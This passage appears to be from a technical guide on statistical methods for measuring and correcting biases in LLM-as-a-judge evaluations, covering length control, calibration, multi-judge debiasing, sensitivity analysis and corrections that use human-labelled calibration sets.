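The gap shrank from 41 percentage points to 10 for the baseline model and almost vanished for Mixtral. It fell only from 14 points to 12 for the June 2023 GPT-4, and grew slightly for GPT-3.5. The controlled win rates are mostly higher, so the gaps are smaller relative to them, and the paper's normalised measure of variation fell from 25% to 10%. The remaining gaps could come from real differences in quality or from length bias that the regression did not remove.

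The second test was agreement with people. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The size of the improvement depends on which human ranking is used. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison and got a rise from 0.927 to 0.975 with Arena's February 2024 ranking, but only from 0.944 to 0.953 with the August ranking, which had more models. With a version of the August ranking that itself controlled for length, the correlation rose from 0.917 to 0.969.

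Controlling for length changed some models' rankings substantially. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging the win rates on longer and shorter answers. This average correlated at 0.95 with Arena, but truncating answers raised it by 40.8 points.

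### Use in 2026

Researchers still use the method. *SP^2DPO* (2026) and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) both report length-controlled win rates for models trained on preferences. So does *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), which reports that the method needs about 400 items per comparison. A bigger problem is that AlpacaEval's usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is probably no longer available, and win rates from another judge won't be comparable with those on the old leaderboard.

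No single method has replaced it. Newer leaderboards tend to include length in a Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of difficult prompts, has this adjustment built in, and in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) the adjustment lowered one trained model's score from 20.40 to 17.30. For an analyst with pairwise verdicts on many models, the easiest place to start is probably *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind LMArena's leaderboards, which includes an example with style control.

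### A regression for released scores

UltraFeedback has scores and no fixed baseline, so AlpacaEval's regression doesn't fit it directly. Length control also leaves the labels themselves alone. As *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out, it changes the overall win rate but no individual verdict, which is no help to someone choosing pairs for training. A linear regression on the scores can adjust both:

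*score = prompt effect + author effect + b₁ × log₂(length) + b₂ × style₁ + b₃ × style₂ + … + noise*

*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) used a simpler version, with terms for the model, the writing method and the length of the text. The prompt effect gives each prompt its own baseline, so the other coefficients depend only on differences among responses to the same prompt, as in the length audit. The author effects serve as adjusted scores for the models. To adjust the score of an individual response, the analyst subtracts the length and style terms from it.

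In the length audit's invented example, a 400-word response was rated 4.5 and a 200-word response 4.0. If the regression also gives 0.30 points per doubling of length, the adjusted gap is 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.2 points. But the comparison with human ratings in that example put the bias at only 0.14 points per doubling, which would leave a gap of 0.36. The regression removes more than twice as much as it should because people also gave longer responses some credit.

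Scores on a five-point scale bunch at the top, so an ordered logit, a regression for ranked categories, is a useful check.

Responses by GPT-4 and related models are harder to adjust. If the regression has an effect for every author, a separate term for "written by GPT-4" is redundant, because GPT-4's author effect already includes any favouritism. The analyst can replace the author effects with terms for GPT-4 and for other related models, but those terms will combine favouritism with real differences in quality.

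*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulated judge that scores each response at 0.8 times its true quality, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote it. A response with a quality of 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. If the judge's responses are generally worse than the others, the bonus partly hides this, and the average scores look fair. If they are better, the gap in average scores makes the favouritism look larger than it is.

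They solve this by adding a reference score for each response to the regression. Using human ratings of 5,364 responses as the reference, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of their model families, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. Without a reference, I would leave GPT-4 and related models out of a model ranking, or show how the ranking changes under different assumed self-preference bonuses.

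### Subtracting a local trend

If a judge's scores rise with length up to 400 words and then level off, a straight line describes the trend poorly. Huang and colleagues' post-hoc reward calibration fits a curve instead. For each response, it takes the part of the dataset closest in length, a third by default, and fits a line that gives the nearest responses the most weight. It repeats the fit a few times with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the line's value at that length, which is the expected score, from the actual score. Calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

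Suppose responses of about 400 words average 4.1 points and responses of about 200 words average 3.7. Subtracting these averages gives the 400-word response rated 4.5 an adjusted score of +0.4 and the 200-word response rated 4.0 an adjusted score of +0.3, so the gap between them falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the averages at 800 and 1,600 words were both 4.2, the method would not change the gap between responses of those lengths.

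Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench. Accuracy rose by 2.93 points on average, with changes for individual models between −1.03 and +9.01. Applying a flat penalty per character before using the method raised the average gain to 3.11 points. These gains partly reflect the choice of benchmark. The shorter response is correct 60% of the time on RewardBench, which favours any method that reduces a reward model's bias towards longer responses.

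The evidence for GPT-4 as the judge depends less on that test. On AlpacaEval, calibration raised the correlation with Arena's February ranking from 0.927 to 0.974, about as much as the length-controlled win rate did. It raised the correlation with the August ranking from 0.944 to 0.947. A version of the calibration for markdown improved the reward models' accuracy by 1.86 points on average.

They also used calibrated scores for training. They had Llama 3 8B write five answers to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, scored the answers with a reward model, and used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst answers to each prompt.

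| Llama 3 8B | Average length | Length-controlled win rate | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,967 characters | 23.9% | 62.7 |
| DPO, original scores | 2,404 characters | 41.8% | 60.5 |
| DPO, flat length penalty | 1,989 characters | 50.0% | 61.8 |
| DPO, calibrated scores | 1,867 characters | 51.4% | 61.9 |

Calibration prevented the increase in length and recovered some of the lost benchmark performance. The much simpler flat penalty gave most of the same benefit, but its size has to suit each reward model. Neither result rules out reward bias substitution, in which training exploits another feature once length no longer raises the reward.

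The method assumes that quality is, on average, unrelated to length, so it treats the whole trend of scores with length as bias. Huang and colleagues recognise that this assumption can fail, and add a constant that sets how much of the trend to subtract, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. On RewardBench the best value they tried was 1.4, because the correct answers there tend to be short. They could find that value only because RewardBench has correct answers to check against.

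### Using several judges

If several judges have scored the same responses, their disagreements can also be used to reduce self-preference, as in *UDA* (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten models answered 500 prompts and then judged one another's answers in pairs, which gave each judge its own set of Elo ratings for the ten. Elo normally raises the winner's rating by a fixed constant times how unexpected the win was. UDA uses a small neural network to choose the constant for each comparison and soften the verdict.

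The network's inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can learn to give less weight to a win for an answer that resembles the judge's own. It needs no human labels because it is trained to match the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

On these prompts, UDA cut the average standard deviation between judges' ratings by 59%, from 158.5 to 64.8. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then applied the trained network to 100 new prompts that people had labelled. The standard deviation fell by 63%, and the judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

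The plain average of the ten judges did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. Averaging is probably the better choice for someone who already has ten judges, and UDA is more useful for improving an individual judge's ratings. Each correlation is based on only ten models.

Closer agreement between judges did not always mean better ratings. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the standard deviation fell slightly further, to 65.6, but the correlation with human judgments dropped to 0.510, below its starting value.

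### Why a shared bias doesn't cancel

Suppose three judges add 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 undeserved points for each doubling of length. A method that pulls every judge to the average makes all three add 0.20. They now agree perfectly, but their average bias is the same and the least biased judge has become twice as biased. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a preference for long answers if most of the judges have it.

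Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much error judges share. Nine models from seven families labelled whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18*

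Here k is the number of judges and r is the correlation. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

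Many of these items were ambiguous, so people also disagreed on some of the items the judges got wrong. But the nine judges were also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench's response pairs, which are closer to UltraFeedback's task.

Judges from different companies can still share a bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges had the same prompt. Adding harmless padding revealed a verbosity bias of 0.547 in the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 in the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Because both biases are positive, averaging the two judges' scores cannot cancel them.

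### Bias and merit

None of these methods can distinguish bias from real differences in quality. Each replaces the missing human labels with an assumption: that equal length is the right basis for comparison, that quality is unrelated to length, or that the average judge is right. An analyst can't test any of these assumptions with the scores alone.

Length adjustments usually assume that scores should be uncorrelated with length, and essay marking shows how wrong that can be. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that the correlation between score and length on one set of student essays was 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.71 for human markers. An analyst who had only the model's scores would see a clear length trend, and removing it would take the scores further from the human ones. On another set, the correlation was 0.33 for a model and 0.18 for human markers,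 so removing some of the trend would help but removing all of it would be an overcorrection. Human markers may themselves overrate long essays, so their correlation isn't necessarily the right one, but there is no reason to think the right one is zero.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) formally bounds the effect of measured biases, but does not claim that the scores are accurate. The bound can also be misleading if the measurements miss a larger bias.

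### Finding where the conclusion flips

Because the size of the bias is unknown, it is often most honest to report a range of results. Suppose model A's average rating is 0.15 points higher than model B's, with a standard error of 0.03 on the difference, and A's responses are about 1.74 times as long, or 0.8 doublings. If the judge adds b undeserved points per doubling of length, A's corrected lead is 0.15 − 0.8b. For simplicity, the intervals below keep the standard error at 0.03.

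| Assumed bias per doubling (b) | A's corrected lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) |
| 0 | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| 0.10 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| 0.20 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| 0.30 | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |

The lead stops being significant at b = 0.11 or so and disappears at b = 0.15 / 0.8, or about 0.19. Above 0.26, B is significantly better. The table includes a negative value because Maia Polo and colleagues found that some judges underrate long responses.

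The next step is to decide which values of the length bias are plausible. If the whole length trend in the data is 0.30 points per doubling, A stays ahead as long as less than about 63% of the trend is bias. Whether that share is below 63% is much easier to argue about than whether the judge is "biased". For short factual questions, extra length can make an answer worse, so the range should include biases larger than the whole trend.

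If model A is GPT-4 itself, the correction must also subtract any self-preference bonus. With a bonus of s points, the corrected lead is 0.15 − 0.8b − s. A length bias of b = 0.10 and a bonus of s = 0.07 would together erase the lead, although neither would alone. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) recommends plotting the line of combinations that would flip a result, and notes that even moderate biases can overturn a small effect.

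Some features, such as tone, are difficult to count, so the analyst can't estimate a coefficient for them. The analyst can instead report a robustness value, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes as the minimum strength an omitted factor would need to reduce the estimate to zero, if it were equally associated with the outcome and the variable under study. This value is hard to interpret without comparing it with the influence of measured features. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), one result would have become insignificant if an omitted factor had explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the variable under study. Some measured features had far more influence than that, so an unmeasured one might too.

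With pairwise labels, an analyst can count how many errors it would take to overturn a result. If model A wins 540 of 1,000 pairs, 40 more errors in A's favour than in B's would account for its whole lead. *RAW* (2026), which uses a model to label whether a chatbot refused a request, compares similar thresholds with how often an independent judge disagreed with the labels. If a second judge disagrees on 2% of the pairs, an excess of 40 errors in A's favour seems unlikely unless both judges make the same mistakes. If it disagrees on 15%, such an excess is quite possible, and the analyst should check whether the first judge chose A in most of the disagreements.

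## Correcting the analysis with a sample of human labels

An analyst who has human ratings for even a small part of a dataset can measure the judge's errors and remove them from the results. This avoids the untestable assumptions behind adjustments that use only the scores. But a badly drawn sample, or a correction that assumes the judge treats every model alike, can make the results less accurate than the raw scores.

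### Drawing the calibration set

A calibration set is a sample of items that have both judge labels and reference labels. The analyst should draw it at random, with a known probability for each item, though the probabilities can differ. UltraFeedback has about 15,000 responses from each of its 17 models, so a simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 59 from any one model. For comparing two models, drawing 500 responses from each is better, and gives every response from those models a probability of about 1 in 30. An estimate that combines groups with different probabilities must weight each rated response by the inverse of its probability. Hand-picked items have no known probability, and the judge's average error on them is a poor estimate of its average error on the rest.

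Each group being compared also needs enough good and bad responses in the human-labelled sample. If 60% of a model's responses are good, a sample of 100 will include about 40 bad ones, and the estimated share of bad responses that the judge catches will have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With a sample of 500, the margin is about 7 points. Fang and colleagues recommend stratifying this sample by any groups the analysis will compare, and keeping it separate from the examples in the judge's prompt.

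Raters should see the same instruction, full response and grading criteria as GPT-4. For UltraFeedback's four aspect ratings, they should see all four responses to an instruction together, and for the overall score, one at a time. Otherwise the gap between their scores and GPT-4's will partly reflect differences in what they saw. They should not see GPT-4's score or the name of the model that wrote the response. Markdown is an exception, because GPT-4 read the raw symbols but users usually see formatted text. If the analyst cares about usefulness to users, raters should see the formatted version.

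Repeated grades from the same judge are no substitute for human labels. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models grade 250 answers ten times each under three prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten grades from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent grades, because the models mostly repeated their own mistakes.

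### When the raters are biased too

People may also favour long and well-formatted answers, as the Chatbot Arena votes suggest. A correction can only move the results towards the reference labels. If the judge adds 0.30 undeserved points per doubling of length and the raters add 0.10, the corrected results will still have a bias of 0.10 points per doubling.

Clear instructions should help reduce length bias in the human labels. The analyst can ask raters to ignore length unless the extra text is useful, score accuracy and usefulness separately, and write down any errors before giving a score. This probably won't remove a preference that raters don't notice in themselves, so it is worth having specialists rate some of the same responses with more time. If the ordinary raters' scores exceed the specialists' by more on long responses than on short ones, the ordinary raters have a length bias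 of their own.

The correction can also use the second round of ratings. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), raters label an audit sample, and adjudicators settle the labels for a smaller sample drawn from it. Both samples are drawn with known probabilities. One correction removes the judge's errors relative to the raters, and another removes the raters' errors relative to the adjudicators.

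For questions with a right answer, an answer key avoids most matters of taste, but people may still have to apply it. Zhang and Martinez used the VerifyBench benchmark, where at least two people checked each response against a reference answer and a third settled disagreements. The VerifyBench paper reports that a standard rule-based program was right only 66.95% of the time on the easier half, mainly because it failed on answers that were algebraically equivalent to the reference but written differently. Analysts can use a key to calibrate UltraFeedback's truthfulness ratings on some questions, but not its helpfulness ratings.

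### Correcting a yes-or-no rate

The simplest correction applies when the judge marks each response as good or bad. It needs two error rates from the calibration set. Sensitivity is the share of truly good responses that the judge marks as good, and specificity is the share of truly bad ones that it marks as bad. The judge's raw rate of good marks is then:

*raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

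Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for use with medical screening tests:

*corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and marks half of all responses as good. The corrected share of good responses is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or about 0.33.

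Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Apart from a small adjustment for small samples, it rests on this variance:

*variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²*

Here p is the raw rate among n judged responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ good and m₀ bad responses. When n is large, the first term is close to zero, so the width of the interval depends on the number of human labels. A weak judge needs more of these labels because the formula divides by J². Halving J makes the interval about twice as wide, and restoring the precision takes about four times as many labels.

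In their example, the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw rate is 0.3, and an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 calibration items. This case needs unusually few items because the corrected rate is exactly zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. Even so, the formula gives a width of 0.13 with 100 good and 100 bad responses, and gets below 0.1 only with about 200 of each. At a raw rate of 0.5, 200 items in total give a width of about 0.21, and reaching 0.1 would take roughly 900. When Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena data, the average widths were between 0.18 and 0.27, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

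With so many human labels, an analyst could ignore the judge and report the average human verdict. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this average. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the responses are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for higher precision, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

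The method also works for ratings, but a five-point scale requires a table of 25 probabilities, one for each combination of human and judge score. Merging rare scores makes the table easier to estimate.

### Two models and one correction

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every response of a given quality. A judge with a length bias breaks this assumption because it accepts bad answers more often when they are long. This differential error distorts comparisons between models, and applying a single correction to all models can make the distortion worse.

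Suppose a verbose model and a concise one both give good answers 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of good answers from either model. It rejects 80% of the concise model's bad answers but only 60% of the verbose model's.

| | Verbose model | Concise model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 | – |
| Specificity | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |
| Raw rate | 0.70 | 0.62 | 8 points |
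| Corrected with pooled error rates | 0.667 | 0.533 | 13 points |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The raw rates give the verbose model a false lead of 8 points. Pooling the two calibration sets gives a specificity of 0.7 and a J of 0.6. Applying these pooled error rates to both models assumes that the whole gap is real and that the judge has understated it, so the correction divides the gap by J and enlarges it to 0.08 / 0.6 = 0.133. With separate error rates, the corrected rates are (0.70 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 for the verbose model and (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 for the concise one, both equal to 0.60.

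Developers who have human labels for an old model and none for a new one can introduce an error by using the same correction for both. If the concise model is the old one, applying the judge's error rates on its answers to the verbose model would give a corrected rate of (0.70 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.714, a false lead of 11 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style can break their assumption, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. That would help here only if the judge has the same error rates on long answers from both models.

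### A correction that reversed the result

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. He compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Two judges assessed whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the right option. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared correction applied the judges' error rates on Qwen's reasoning to both models.

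The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy on the biology questions, with 95% intervals. A positive number means Gemma 3 did better. The last row uses a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which subtracts a separate estimate of the judge's error for each model.

| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw labels | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
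| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| Prediction-powered, separate | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw labels put it well behind. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave intervals too wide to be useful. Only the prediction-powered estimates had the right sign, and they were nearly three times too large. The results come from a single random split of 717 questions, so chance may explain part of that excess.

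Fiedler proposes two diagnostics that would have given a warning. They are the judge's J on each model's answers and the difference between those values. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, close to guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. The other judge had 0.18 and 0.53, respectively. For both judges, the interval for the difference clearly excluded zero.

A shared correction can be wrong even when J differs little between models. On the maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other. The true difference was +0.003. J can also stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change in opposite directions. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 on one model, and the reverse on another, has a J of 0.5 on both. Using the second model's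 error rates for the first would turn a raw rate of 0.70 into an impossible 1.20. Analysts should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity as well as J.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average score over the whole dataset and subtracts the judge's average error in the calibration set:

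*estimate = average judge score − average of (judge score − human score)*

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the verbose model's answers in the full dataset. In the calibration set it accepts 72% and people accept 61%, so its average error is 0.11 and the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59. The same method works for scores on a scale. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels the estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the calibration items come from the same population as the rest.

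That condition matters when an analyst reuses an old calibration set. If the old set has a larger share of good answers than the new data, Rogan-Gladen still works as long as sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues show that the prediction-powered estimate, however, becomes biased. A fresh random sample from each compared group avoids the problem.

An inaccurate judge adds noise to the estimate. A later version, called PPI++, therefore gives the judge's scores a weight, λ:

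*estimate = average human score + λ × (judge's average in the full dataset − judge's average in the calibration set)*

The software picks the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best λ for the verbose model is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 0.61 + 0.57 × (0.70 − 0.72), or about 0.60.

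The methods differ a good deal in precision. The next table assumes 500 human labels for each of the two invented models and a very large number of judge labels.

| Method | Average estimate of the gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | 0 | ±8.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0 | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0 | ±4.7 points |

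The best of these methods cuts the margin to 4.7 points, a reduction of less than a quarter compared with using only the human labels. Reaching 4.7 points with human labels alone would take about 820 per model, so the judge's labels reduce the margin as much as about 320 more human labels per model would.

The saving depends on the squared correlation between judge and human labels, which is 0.29 for the verbose model and 0.50 for the concise one. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a judge is worth using if this figure is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections to nine common significance tests. It requires at least 15 human labels to produce statistics, but most comparisons need far more.

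Arawjo also found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, tests on raw judge scores produced false positives most often when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, which is when researchers feel safest relying on the judge. A likely reason is that a very consistent judge leaves little noise in the data, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

### Correcting a regression

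A similar correction works for regressions of quality on the length, topic or format of a response. Wang and Li describe a version with four steps.

1. Give every response a predicted human score. The simplest prediction is the judge's own score.
2. For each response that people rated, subtract the prediction from the human score and divide the result by the probability of drawing that response.
3. Add this number to the prediction. Responses that nobody rated keep their predicted score.
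4. Run the ordinary regression on the new scores for the whole dataset.

For a rated response, steps 2 and 3 amount to:

*corrected score = prediction + (human score − prediction) / probability of selection*

Suppose the judge gives a response 4, people would give it 3, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled for human labelling. If the response is in the sample, its corrected score is 4 + (3 − 4) × 20 = −16. If it isn't, the score stays at 4. Over many possible samples, the corrected score averages 0.05 × (−16) + 0.95 × 4 = 3, which is the human score, even though −16 is far outside the five-point scale. The regression therefore estimates the slope that a full set of human labels would have given, however biased the judge is. The large individual corrections make the estimate noisy when the sample is small, and the standard errors have to reflect this.

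Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the first step. It fits a model on the human-rated responses to predict the human score from the judge's score and other variables, which for UltraFeedback could include length, formatting and author. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, the model can learn to adjust their scores downward, so the remaining errors are smaller and the regression is more precise. To keep a response's own human label from influencing its prediction, the analyst divides the data into, say, five parts and predicts the scores in each part with a model fitted on the other four.

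Both methods assume that the human scores are the right target and that every response had a known, non-zero chance of selection, but they assume nothing about the judge's errors. The usual confidence intervals also require a reasonably large number of human labels. When one instruction has several rated responses, the analyst should cluster by instruction.

Neither method is always better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared them at realistic sample sizes and found a trade-off between bias and variance. According to *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, this benchmark shows that the learned correction is often more efficient, though results vary by setting.

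An analyst who uses the judge's score as a predictor needs software that can correct errors in predictors. Of the packages Fang and colleagues list, dsl and pspa can correct errors in both predictors and the outcome, while ppi_py corrects errors only in the outcome.

These methods correct averages and slopes. They shouldn't be used to select individual responses, as the corrected score of −16 shows. For filtering, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge's stated probability that one answer is better, so that it matches people's choices within groups defined by features such as length or model family. This adjustment improved the judge's predictions on several sets of human preferences, but it can't supply information the judge lacks. Zhang and Martinez found that when J was small, adding some human labels improved the estimated share of good answers but not the classification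 of individual ones.

### Are the judge's labels worth adding?

The largest test of these corrections is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to wrong conclusions caused by a researcher's choice of model and prompt, whether deliberate or not. The study covered 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as finding the political leaning of a manifesto. Baumann and colleagues used 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from human labels on the same texts.

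The rate of wrong conclusions, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. When human labels showed no difference, 26% of the tests for GPT-4o gave a significant result. When they showed a difference, 32% of the tests missed it and 4% found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The reference conclusions depend on a significance threshold, so some mismatches are borderline cases in which the two estimates barely differ.

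Using 100 human labels alone reduced the false positive rate to about 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave a rate of 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method that concentrates human effort on likely errors also reduced false positives, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any of the corrections. How the researchers chose which texts to label made little difference.

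Other evidence is also mixed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers' ratings. Adding the judge's predictions to the human labels removed almost all bias but gave wider intervals than the human labels alone at every sample size. Wang and Li, who used newer models, found that design-based supervised learning beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset when it used the models' full probabilities. They measured the average error in regression coefficients, which doesn't depend on a significance threshold. But their human-only baseline used the same constant for every unlabelled text, and an ordinary regression on the labelled texts might have done better.

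In theory, a well-chosen weight keeps the judge's labels from making the estimate much worse in a large sample. With a few hundred labels, the weight itself is uncertain, so it makes sense to calculate both the human-only and the corrected estimates. An analyst who has to choose between them should set a rule before seeing the results, since picking the more convenient estimate afterwards could also lead to a wrong conclusion.

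### Keeping the judge's probabilities

Most datasets record only the label a judge chose, so a label with a 51% probability looks the same as one with a 99% probability. Wang and Li tested whether keeping the probabilities reduces the number of human labels an analysis needs. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for each category in three datasets, on opinion in news sentences, hate speech and protest events. They ran each analysis twice, once with the probabilities and once with only the most likely category.

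The probabilities gave more accurate regression coefficients in five of nine comparisons without human labels, and in all nine with a correction. The average error fell by 3.4% to 20.8% when the correction used the model's output directly, and by 0.6% to 4.1% when it used a learned prediction. The reduction with the learned method was equivalent to saving about 6% to 12% of the human labels at the smaller sample sizes on the news and protest data.

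The single-category results also show that the direct correction may add little to human labels. On the protest data, human labels alone gave an average error of 5.19 percentage points. Adding a model's single labels through the direct correction made the error slightly worse for all three models, at 5.21 to 5.40 points. Adding the probabilities lowered it to between 4.38 and 4.53.

UltraFeedback doesn't include GPT-4's probabilities, but its original ratings contain more information than the "chosen" and "rejected" pairs. Saving the probabilities in new datasets takes no extra human work.

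### What a paper should report

A paper that bases conclusions on a judge's labels should include enough detail for readers to see how much those conclusions depend on the judge. The list below combines the recommendations of Fiedler and of Baumann and colleagues with the points above.

- The exact dataset copy, the judge version and prompt if known, and the rule that turned ratings into the final label.
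- The quantity the paper estimates, such as the share of correct answers or people's average rating, and whether the figures are raw or corrected.
- How the researchers drew the calibration set, with its size and selection probabilities in each compared group.
- Who the raters were, what they saw, what instructions they had and how often they agreed.
- Sensitivity, specificity and J for each group, with intervals, and the difference in J between groups. For numerical scores, the average difference between judge and human scores in each group serves the same purpose.
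- Raw, human-only and corrected estimates side by side, with a statement of which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.
- Every judge, prompt and correction that the researchers tried, and which of these choices they made before seeing the results.
- The human labels, judge labels and code, so that others can repeat the correction.

If J is low or clearly differs between groups, the paper should make a weaker claim, even if one of the estimates looks convincing. For the two invented models, an honest summary would be that the judge put the verbose model 8 points ahead, but after correction with 500 human labels per model, the estimated gap was zero (95% interval −4.7 to 4.7 points).
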